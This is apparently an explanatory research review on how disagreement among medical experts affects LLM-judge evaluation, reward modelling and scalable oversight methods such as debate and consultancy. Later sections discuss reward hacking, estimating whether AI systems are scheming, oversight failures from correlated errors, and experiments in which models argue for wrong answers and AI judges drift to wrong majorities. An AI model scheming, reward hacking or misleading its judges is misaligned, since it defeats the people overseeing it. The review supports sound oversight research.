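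MedExpert, an older dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, also had incomplete labels. Cecil and Freedman asked doctors to review 65 passages that the LLM judge had flagged and MedExpert's annotators had not. The doctors found errors in 51 of them, including a claim that bleeding after amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus, is normal. They also reviewed 59 passages that the annotators had flagged and the judge had not, and found errors in 32. However, the doctors used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's annotators, who had concentrated on possible harm to patients.

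### Reviewing only the suspected errors

In both datasets, nobody reviewed the passages that the annotators and the LLM judge had both accepted, except for the 35 in which everyone had missed an inserted error. This makes a detector look better if its own flags helped to build the reference.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 passages contain an error. The annotators find 40 of the errors and a detector finds 100, including 20 that the annotators also found. Neither raises any false alarms. Reviewers who never make mistakes then check every passage on which the annotators and the detector disagree. The reference now contains 120 errors, and the detector appears to have found 100 / 120 = 83% of them. It really found only 50% of all the errors, because the reference leaves out the 80 that both the detector and the annotators missed and the reviewers therefore never checked.

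A second detector is just as good and also finds 100 of the 200 errors, independently of the first. We would expect 60 of those to be among the 120 in the reference. The other 40 are real errors that nobody has reviewed, so they count as false alarms:

| | True precision | Measured precision | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Second detector | 100% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

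Cecil and Freedman checked for this effect by running GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt. Measured against the reference that included the doctors' verdicts, its median precision was 82%, down from 90%, and its median recall was 67%, down from 71%. Nine runs of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a median precision of 83% and recall of 59%. GPT-5's first run had helped build the reference, so its higher recall may only mean that it tends to find the same errors each time. Nobody reviewed the new flags, so some of the apparent false alarms are probably real errors.

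Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long known about this problem. They sometimes use discrepancy analysis, which compares a new test with an imperfect one and applies a third test only to patients for whom the first two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that this method is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also gives special attention to its problems.

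Developers can correct much of the bias by having reviewers check a random sample of the passages that nobody flagged. In the invented example, 880 passages are outside the reference. If reviewers checked 100 of them, they would probably find about nine errors, which suggests about 80 among all 880. With the 120 known errors, the estimated total is 200, and the first detector's estimated recall falls from 83% to about 50%.

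### Forced choices and response sets

Even a complete set of labels can be misleading if reviewers have to answer yes or no when they consider both answers reasonable. The chatbot called long-term fatigue a "known complication" of spotted fever. A doctor might accept this if "known" means reported by other doctors, but reject it if "known" means well established.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare two ways of asking. In a forced choice, the rater has to pick one option. In a response set, the rater marks every option that is reasonable. Suppose two groups of ten doctors judge the passage about spotted fever, and doctors who accept both answers are equally likely to pick either one when forced to choose:

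| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only "error" reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Consider only "no error" reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Consider both reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Forced to choose: "error" | 6 | 6 |
| Forced to choose: "no error" | 4 | 4 |

The two groups made identical forced choices, but a detector that flags the passage contradicts four doctors in the first group and none in the second. One that passes it contradicts six in the first group and two in the second.

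Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal the response sets unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers are reasonable. For example, the instructions could add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

Where they cannot write such instructions, they recommend comparing response sets directly. For each option, they find the share of human raters who accept it and the share of the LLM judge's repeated answers that accept it. They then square the differences and add them up. Suppose a judge accepts "error" every time and "no error" 80% of the time. Those are the second group's shares exactly, so its score against that group is 0, the best possible. In the first group, 60% of the doctors accept "error" and 40% accept "no error", so the score is

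(1.0 − 0.6)² + (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.32

People and models may resolve the same doubt differently. A doctor and an LLM judge might each consider both "error" and "no error" reasonable, but the doctor picks "error" and the judge picks "no error". A forced-choice test would count this as a disagreement. It would also count two raters as agreeing if they picked the same answer, even if only one of them considered the alternative reasonable.

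Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. They used human ratings to choose the best judge for each task, then measured how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice comparison performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, the model that ranked first as a judge of toxicity using response sets ranked second to last using forced choices.

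The 31% is a worst case and depends on simulated human opinions. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on the models' own behaviour. If people rarely accept both answers, the advantage of response sets may be small. In the earlier version, comparing the full spread of forced choices, instead of only the most common answer, worked nearly as well as response sets until the assumed rate reached about 20% to 30%. None of the tasks involved medical experts, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

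Response sets also take more effort from raters, but developers may not need them for every item. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct most of the problem in the remaining forced-choice ratings.

Response sets can still contain slips. A doctor who misreads a dose may confidently mark only "no error", and this looks like a difference of opinion. Cecil and Freedman note that their data cannot separate mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, from true disagreement. Asking raters to review their own reasons later, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did in their experiment on pairs of statements, would expose some of these slips.

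### When LLM judges disagree

Some developers avoid the cost of human raters by comparing detectors with one another. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. They trained two small models as coaches, one based on Qwen3-8B and the other on Granite-4.1-8B, and collected 200 answers from each. Five LLM judges received the same instructions for identifying hallucinations:

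| Judge | Qwen coach: answers flagged | Granite coach: answers flagged | Flags that no other judge shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 39 |

The hallucination rate measured for the Qwen coach ranged from 4.5% to 39%, depending on the judge. The choice of judge also changed the measured gap between the Qwen and Granite coaches. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged the Qwen coach 17.5 percentage points more often, while the other judges found gaps of 1 to 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

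No dental expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows whether the 39 flags raised only by GPT-6.1 Sol are real hallucinations or false alarms. A majority vote of the judges would reject all 39, even if every one was correct. Granite-4.2-30B, in contrast, passed 79 answers that at least two other judges had flagged. DeShong and colleagues treat the comparison only as a way to choose candidates for expert review, since a shared bias can also make judges agree.

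Smaller models can agree even less. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models label whether chatbots' answers to mental health questions suggested managing symptoms at home, seeking medical care, or seeing a specialist or having tests. The average kappa between the models was 0.118. This figure does not measure agreement about hallucinations, and much of the disagreement came from one model that labeled nearly every answer as suggesting both home management and medical care. The other two had a kappa of 0.480 for home management and 0.375 for specialists and tests.

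Even those two models could support opposite conclusions. A chatbot suggested medical care more often for users' questions that lacked detail than for detailed ones according to one model, and less often according to the other. Both differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using several LLM judges and publishing the agreement between them.

Judges agree much more often when questions have short, settled answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), three LLM judges gave the same verdict on 97.73% of sampled answers to trivia questions. High agreement on trivia therefore doesn't show that the same judges would agree about medical advice.

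Disagreement about individual answers does not always change how error detectors rank. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares methods that use a model's uncertainty to predict when it will hallucinate. Replacing the LLM judge barely changed the ranking of the methods, with rank correlations between 0.906 and 0.995. Yet for one model, the two judges gave the same label to only 71.86% of the responses. A developer may therefore be able to use either judge to choose the best method, but a doctor cannot rely on either to determine whether a particular answer is wrong.

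A single LLM judge can also change its verdict from one run to the next, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette*. Developers should therefore run a judge several times and report how much its flags vary.

### Reporting a detector's results

A report on a detector should state who judged the passages and what evidence they had. Readers who know only that medical experts checked the passages can't tell much about how carefully the facts were checked. In the chatbot study, the first-pass medical professionals found only 12% of the errors in the reference that included the doctors' verdicts, compared with 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different passages, so this doesn't prove that the researchers were better at the task. But the researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory.

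The report should also include the question the raters answered and whether they had seen the detector's flags or comments. Cecil and Freedman had annotators rate both whole answers and separate passages. Among short answers in which every passage was later judged wrong, the most common rating for the whole answer was "fully accurate". A detector tested on ratings of whole answers could appear to raise false alarms when it had found real errors in the details.

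As with test scores, developers should report results separately for each level of agreement. Suppose three doctors independently judge 500 randomly chosen passages without seeing a detector's flags:

| Doctors who reported an error | Passages | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 19 (5%) |
| One | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Two | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| All three | 40 | 36 (90%) |

The detector flagged 93 passages. Its precision and recall depend on how many doctors must report an error before the passage counts as wrong:

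| Doctors required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 80% | 62% |
| At least two | 58% | 77% |
| All three | 39% | 90% |

A developer could truthfully advertise 80% precision or 90% recall by choosing a different rule for each figure. The full table prevents this and shows where the detector is reliable. The detector flags 90% of the passages that all three doctors consider wrong, and 5% of those that none of them considers wrong.

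Calling these figures "accuracy" would imply that the doctors were always right. In *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, which addresses the same problem in laboratory tests, the preferred terms when the reference is imperfect are "positive agreement" and "negative agreement". The developer could report 77% positive agreement with the majority of three doctors.

The 38 flags on contested passages are neither clear successes nor clear false alarms. If doctors had marked every reasonable answer, the developer could also report how many of these flags at least two doctors would accept. A hospital could then decide whether to block such passages automatically or show them to a doctor with the reason for each flag.

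## What does a reward model learn from divided experts?

Developers also train reward models on expert judgements, then use the reward models' scores to train language models. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the experts disagree, the single score for each answer has to represent all their judgements.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

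P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is A's reward minus B's. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a larger gap brings the chance closer to 100%. The gap that fits a given split is

gap = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

Suppose ten gastroenterologists compare two replies about the flat, pale polyp. Reply A calls it serrated and recommends removal, while reply B calls it hyperplastic and recommends leaving it alone. If six doctors prefer A, the gap between the two replies' rewards is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If nine do, the gap is about 2.2.

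The reward model learns a gap of 0 from an even split, whatever the doctors' reasons. They may think the replies are equally good and choose more or less at random. Or five may think that B puts the patient at risk of cancer, while the other five think that A recommends a pointless procedure.

Many developers record only the majority's choice, so a six-to-four vote becomes "A is better", as it would if all ten doctors had agreed. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' reward scores is then infinite, although in practice training stops long before that.

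Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared reward models trained on split votes with models trained on majority labels. With one set of training data, the majority-label model had a Brier score of 0.295 on the PPE-P benchmark, which was worse than the split-vote model's 0.236 and worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. On a second benchmark, RewardBench, the majority-label model did slightly better than the split-vote model (0.194 compared with 0.209).

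With three or more answers, majority labels can even change which answer gets the highest reward. Imagine that 100 doctors rank three replies:

| Doctors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Serrated: remove it | Uncertain: remove it and test it | Hyperplastic: leave it |
| 49 | Uncertain: remove it and test it | Hyperplastic: leave it | Serrated: remove it |

"Serrated" beats both "uncertain" and "hyperplastic" by 51 votes to 49, and "uncertain" beats "hyperplastic" by 100 to 0. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley–Terry training on unlimited split votes ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the others, a rule called the Borda count. If all three replies are equally common in the data, the averages are 74.5% for "uncertain", 51% for "serrated" and 24.5% for "hyperplastic",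 so "uncertain" gets the highest reward. With majority labels, only the number of comparisons won matters, so "serrated" gets the highest reward because it wins both of its comparisons.

The Borda count suits this example because every doctor ranks "uncertain" first or second. Critics object that it can also favour bland answers over better ones that divide people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the same rule applies when raters differ for reasons the data doesn't record, such as the cut-offs they use.

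### From a narrow majority to near certainty

A gap of 0.41 is small, but the next stage of training can make it decisive. Developers usually train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers, this means

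new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(gap/β)

The table shows the effect of a 60/40 split among the doctors:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Chance of A, starting from 50% | Chance of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, then when β is 1 it gives each reply as often as the doctors chose it. When β is 0.1, it almost always gives reply A, although four in ten doctors prefer B.

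*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. More data may not help either, because the ideal solution can differ from the spread of human answers, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β can narrow a model's answers even further if the model cannot reach the ideal solution.

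Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Ideally, the trained model then gives reply A 60% of the time, whatever the starting model did. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. The researchers did not measure the mismatch with people's preferences, and any errors in the reward model would remain.

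### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can keep more information by giving each answer an average reward, r, and a spread, s. Fang and colleagues assume that opinions of an answer follow a bell curve with this average and standard deviation. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

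Comparisons alone cannot determine the spread. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap divided by the combined spread must be about 0.25. A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits the votes, but so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Multiplying every reward and every spread by ten leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. If the raters split evenly between two replies, the gap is 0 and any spread fits, so we still can't tell from that comparison whether the doctors are indifferent or sharply opposed.

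Fang and colleagues solve this with anchors, which are yes-or-no labels for individual answers, such as "at least acceptable" and "good". Suppose these two thresholds lie at −1 and +1 on the reward scale:

| | At least acceptable | Good | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Reply Y | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

For reply X, the percentages place the thresholds one standard deviation below and above the average, so the spread is 1. For reply Y, the thresholds are only half a standard deviation from the average, so the spread is 2. The replies would tie in a direct comparison, but the anchors show that Y divides the doctors more.

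With one training dataset, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.4% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to between 79.9% and 83.8%. A model with a spread but no anchors scored 78.7%. With other training data, however, one anchored model scored 58.2% on PPE-P, compared with 59.3% for the Bradley–Terry model.

The anchors in these experiments came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may come from those models' knowledge rather than from using a spread. The anchors also could not show whether people disagreed about an answer, because the researchers made both labels from a single score. A medical developer could avoid both problems by asking several doctors to rate each answer.

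A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits doctors' opinions badly if half consider an answer excellent and half dangerous. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from image generation that allows several peaks. A language model first converts the question and answer into a list of numbers. A small network then starts with random noise and uses the list to remove it step by step until a reward remains. Repeating the process 32 times gives 32 rewards, which can form separate clusters.

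The researchers compared these rewards with repeated human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. People often disagreed even about correctness, with ratings at least two points apart for 42% of answers. For helpfulness, the diffusion model matched the spread of human ratings better than three simple alternatives on every measure. For correctness, it was best on only one of three measures. On the other two, predicting the dataset's overall spread of ratings for every answer worked slightly better.

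The model's rewards for correctness formed separate clusters for 55% of the answers on which people's ratings differed by at least two points, but also for 38% of the answers on which people nearly agreed. Separate clusters are therefore only weak evidence of a real dispute.

The spread is more useful for deciding when to ask for help than for choosing an answer. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers' rewards were hardest to tell apart, accuracy on a helpfulness test rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A hospital could send such cases to a doctor. When the model had to choose among 32 answers, lowering the scores of those with a wide spread raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 57.8%. For ordinary scoring, the researchers average the 32 rewards, so an answer rated both excellent and dangerous again gets a mediocre score.

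### Discounting disputed rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the reward where annotators disagree:

adjusted score = average score / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

The uncertainty combines the standard deviation of the annotators' scores with disagreement among several of the AI system's own estimates, and λ controls how much it lowers the score. Suppose λ is 1 and we ignore the system's own uncertainty. If three annotators score an answer 7, 9 and 11, the average is 9 and the standard deviation is 2, so the adjusted score is 9/(1 + 2) = 3. An answer that all three score 4 still scores 4 after the adjustment, so it ranks higher.

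Singha tested the method on simulated walking robots and in grid mazes, where traps offered rewards that distracted the system from its real goal. In the main comparison, the discount cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes the lower reward to avoiding the traps, but the system may also have rarely reached the goal, which was worth 10. The annotators were simulated too, and none of the tests involved language models.

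The method assumes that rewards are least accurate where annotators disagree most. In medicine, discounting those rewards could discourage a model from diagnosing breast atypia or early melanoma even when the diagnosis is right, because specialists often disagree about both. Vague statements that nobody objects to would score better. A mistake that all annotators share would keep its full reward.

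When scores are negative, the discount also makes a harmful answer look less harmful just because annotators disagree about how harmful it is. If they score it −4, −6 and −8, the discount changes its average from −6 to −2.

### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Someone who votes for one answer may still find others acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three model-written responses to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable. The 107 prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, and three participants judged the responses to each prompt. For 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses had majority approval, so a method that kept only the winner would discard other responses that most of the judges accepted.

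The 79% is about what we would expect if participants had accepted responses at random at their overall rate of 65%. Each response would then have had a 72% chance of majority approval, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses that a majority approved. So the figure shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree about which ones.

Bradley–Terry training keeps the runner-up answer but gives it a lower reward, and a small β can then make it very rare. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so their study does not show how rare the answer would become in practice.

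They also note that a ranking cannot distinguish an invalid answer from a valid one that fewer people chose. For example, someone could say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. Both answers are defensible because the question has two meanings. But "serrated" and "hyperplastic" are competing claims about the same polyp, and at least one is wrong.

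### Values and diagnoses

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) lists three ways a model can represent several views: covering the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adopting a particular set of values on request (steerable pluralism), and giving each view in proportion to how many people hold it (distributional pluralism). All three can make sense for questions of value, such as how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of cancer.

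Distributional pluralism is a poor way to handle a disputed diagnosis. If 100 patients had polyps that looked the same, the model would match the doctors' votes by telling 60 that theirs was serrated and 40 that theirs was hyperplastic, so each patient's diagnosis would depend on chance. Telling 98 of them without qualification that their polyps were serrated would be more consistent but would hide the disagreement. Each patient needs an answer that describes it, such as "This looks more like a serrated lesion, but specialists could reasonably disagree."

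Steerable pluralism suits the decision whether to remove a polyp better than it suits the diagnosis. A patient who is very worried about cancer may reasonably want a polyp removed when the chance that it is serrated is only 10%. But the worry does not raise that chance, so a model that adjusted its diagnosis to suit the patient would only be telling them what they feared or hoped.

Developers could therefore train on the parts of an answer separately. They could check the diagnosis against pathology or later outcomes where these are reliable. If experts disagree only about how to weigh a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, the reward should favour answers that explain the choice. If the diagnosis itself remains uncertain, the reward should favour answers that say so.

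### Rubrics written by doctors

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, so it can reward these parts separately. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used doctors' rubrics to train a model in *ClinAlign*. They collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two model-written answers, and asked three physicians to choose the better answer. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest (about 3,150). The researchers used the majority's choice for every pair.

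GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then drafted a rubric from the question, the two answers and the winning choice. Its instructions did not include the vote count, so a two-to-one decision looked the same as a unanimous one.

Three votes per pair are too few to show how divided physicians in general are. The three votes would agree on about 55% of pairs if, on every pair, 82% of all physicians favoured the same answer, but also if physicians were evenly split on 60% of the pairs and agreed on the rest. In the first case, the majority of three would match most physicians' choice about 91% of the time. In the second, the majority label on 60% of the pairs would be random.

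Lyu and colleagues handled disagreements about the rubrics more carefully. One physician suggested changes to each draft and another checked them, repeating this until both agreed. They agreed on 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round and never needed more than three. The work took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes of physicians' time per question, which left little time to examine difficult disputes.

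Training a small model with the doctors' rubrics raised its score on the hard section of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. Training with GPT-5.1's unrevised drafts raised it to 21.2%, so the doctors' revisions added less than two points. On the full test, the revisions added about four points, from 46.9% to 51.0%. These scores cannot show whether the majority was right in the two-to-one votes.

The researchers and physicians also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles. One is that when only an examination or test can settle a serious or complex question, a model should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to reduce the uncertainty. Both gastroenterologists could approve of an answer about the polyp if it followed this principle.

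*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) leaves out disputed criteria instead of taking a vote. Three language models propose criteria separately, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, rated them as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model. However, the three models may make the same mistakes. If they disagree about a treatment, the fourth model drops the criterion, and only two general criteria, for factual correctness and appropriateness, can catch a confident recommendation.

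*ConRub-Med* also gives 1 point for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Under ordinary yes-or-no grading, missing and wrong content both earn 0, so guessing carries no penalty. The new scoring raised the model's result on the hard section of HealthBench from 32.7% to 36.4%. For disputed content, the judge still has to decide what counts as wrong.

*MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical conversations, keeps a criterion if at least two of three experts vote for it. Like the other two projects, it has no separate place in its rubric for the minority view. A developer could include both views by replacing "recommends removal" with "explains why some specialists would remove the polyp and others would not".

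### Keeping experts' mistakes

In the diffusion study, 24% of answers received both low and high ratings for correctness. Some of those ratings must be wrong unless the raters understood "correct" differently, and a reward model that matched every rating would reproduce the mistakes.

Majority labels remove a mistake only when most experts avoid it. In the experiment on inattention, 33 of 50 radiologists failed to report the breast mass. If a developer treated the reports as votes, the majority label would be "no mass". Labels that recorded the split would keep the 34% of votes for a mass. But if the model started from even odds and β were 0.1, the chance that it reported the mass would still fall to about 0.1%.

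Developers should therefore look for slips before deciding which disagreements to preserve, for example by asking experts to review their own reasons, as the annotators did in the experiment on pairs of statements.

This would not remove mistakes that all the experts share. When they all choose the same wrong answer, there are no split votes to preserve. If they also give it the same score, there is no spread to model or disagreement to discount.

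## Can scalable oversight work without expert agreement?

Researchers usually test a scalable oversight method by giving people AI help with questions that are too hard for them, then comparing their answers with those of experts. If medical students correctly classify 60% of polyps on their own and 80% with help, the method seems to work.

This conclusion depends on the experts being right. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the experts' key is wrong on a share e of the questions, independently of the students' mistakes. On those questions, students lose marks for right answers and gain them for wrong ones, so

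measured gain = true gain × (1 − 2e)

If e is 20%, the students score 56% alone and 68% with help, so a true gain of 20 points is measured as 12. Detecting the smaller gain as reliably takes nearly three times as many answers. If the experts split evenly on every question and the key follows one of them at random, e is 50%, and even a perfect method would show no gain.

The key can also favour a bad method. If the experts who wrote it tend to mistake serrated lesions for hyperplastic polyps, a method that teaches students to make the same mistake will raise their scores, and one that helps them recognise serrated lesions will lower their scores.

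### Tasks without clear criteria

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why this problem matters for AI safety in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They examine a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of the research meant to keep later systems safe. At each stage, people and AI systems would combine the findings into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work.

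Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but their judgement on others is systematically flawed. Deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about another may be one of these. Training an AI system on people's approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones they miss.

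One response is to split a hard judgement into easier parts, have people check each part, and combine the results. One obstacle, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that some parts will still require judgement, and experts may disagree about those too. This happens in medicine. The colitis scale breaks severity down into blood vessels, bleeding and ulcers, yet the kappa between readers was only 0.47. A pathologist can reduce a HER2 score to the percentage of cancer cells that are stained, but estimates of 9% and 11% still lead to different scores. Splitting a task helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

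The second obstacle is that errors in different parts can be correlated. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an AI system is safe, and each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. If the odds of safety start out even, ten independent studies would raise them to 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption and would always give the same result, they count as only one study, and the odds are 3 to 1. Anyone who treated them as independent would be almost certain that the system was safe when there was a 25% chance that it was not. Statistical estimates of readers' error rates go wrong in the same way when two readers have learned the same bad habit.

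Bowkis and colleagues propose studying these problems by testing oversight methods on tasks that a specialist can judge easily and other people cannot, using the specialist's answer as the truth. The medical evidence supports this for some questions. Pathologists matched the expert panel on 96% of invasive breast cancers, so the panel's diagnosis is a fair test of whether a method helps students recognise them. They matched it on only 48% of atypia cases, so a student's score on those would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

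Testing only on invasive cancer would avoid the problem, but it would not show that a method works on the fuzzy tasks that prompted the proposal, because questions on which experts reliably agree are crisp, or close to it, by the paper's definition. Such tests also cannot show whether a method helps people catch a mistake that all the specialists share.

The paper also proposes using completed research projects whose results the AI system has not seen. This is a better test for disputed questions because the answer comes from a later finding instead of an opinion. In medicine, researchers could show people old prostate samples and compare their predictions with the patients' deaths over the following decade. The researchers would not have to wait, since the decade has already passed, but they would still have to account for the treatment each patient received.

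### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less about the subject decides which is right. Proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the model defending the truth should win more often.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether each claim was true, and the judges were people with either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In a comparison known as consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the consultant argued against judges who had been right, about half of them gave up the right answer.

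*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant.

The gain from debate is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would have risen even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them with others, improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. The three groups together improved from about 48% to 59%, which is still a useful gain.

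Neither study tested a dispute between experts. The COVID-19 claims divided the public, but experts had already checked them against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues also excluded claims whose answers were likely to change over time. Carro and colleagues wrote their true and false statements themselves and acknowledge that no specialists verified them.

Debate assumes that one of the two answers is right and that the judge can tell which from the arguments. With the flat, pale polyp, one model would argue for "serrated" and the other for "hyperplastic", and the judge would have to choose a winner even if the image could not settle the matter. Asking the judge for a probability would at least allow an answer near 50%. Debate also relies on each model to point out the other's mistakes, but two copies of one model may share a mistake, and then neither will point it out.

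### More than one judge

As with medical panels, adding judges to a debate helps most when they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after. With more weight given to confident judges, the final accuracy was 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

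AI judges tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. The researchers instructed some judges to start with a true belief about the subject and others with a false one, then had them discuss the debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Mixing models may therefore help, but the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, which may explain some of the difference.

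Even different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. The paper explains this with a formula. If K judges have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is proportional to

(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

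If five judges have equal error variance, averaging their scores reduces that variance to 0.2 times a single judge's when their errors are independent, but only to 0.84 times when the correlation between each pair of judges' errors is 0.8. Five judges who share most of their mistakes are therefore little better than one.

Debate also helps AI judges less reliably than it helps people. When the judges weren't instructed to hold any beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when AI judges made mistakes, they usually accepted a wrong answer. Such mistakes made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 comparisons. A developer who used such a judge to look for hallucinations would therefore miss many of them.

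### Simply asking the model

Consultancy is an easy method to beat because researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that an ordinary model usually chooses the right answer to questions it can handle. A judge who believes everything such a model writes will be as accurate as the model, without overseeing it.

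Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore compared oversight methods with simply consulting a model that chose its own answers. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

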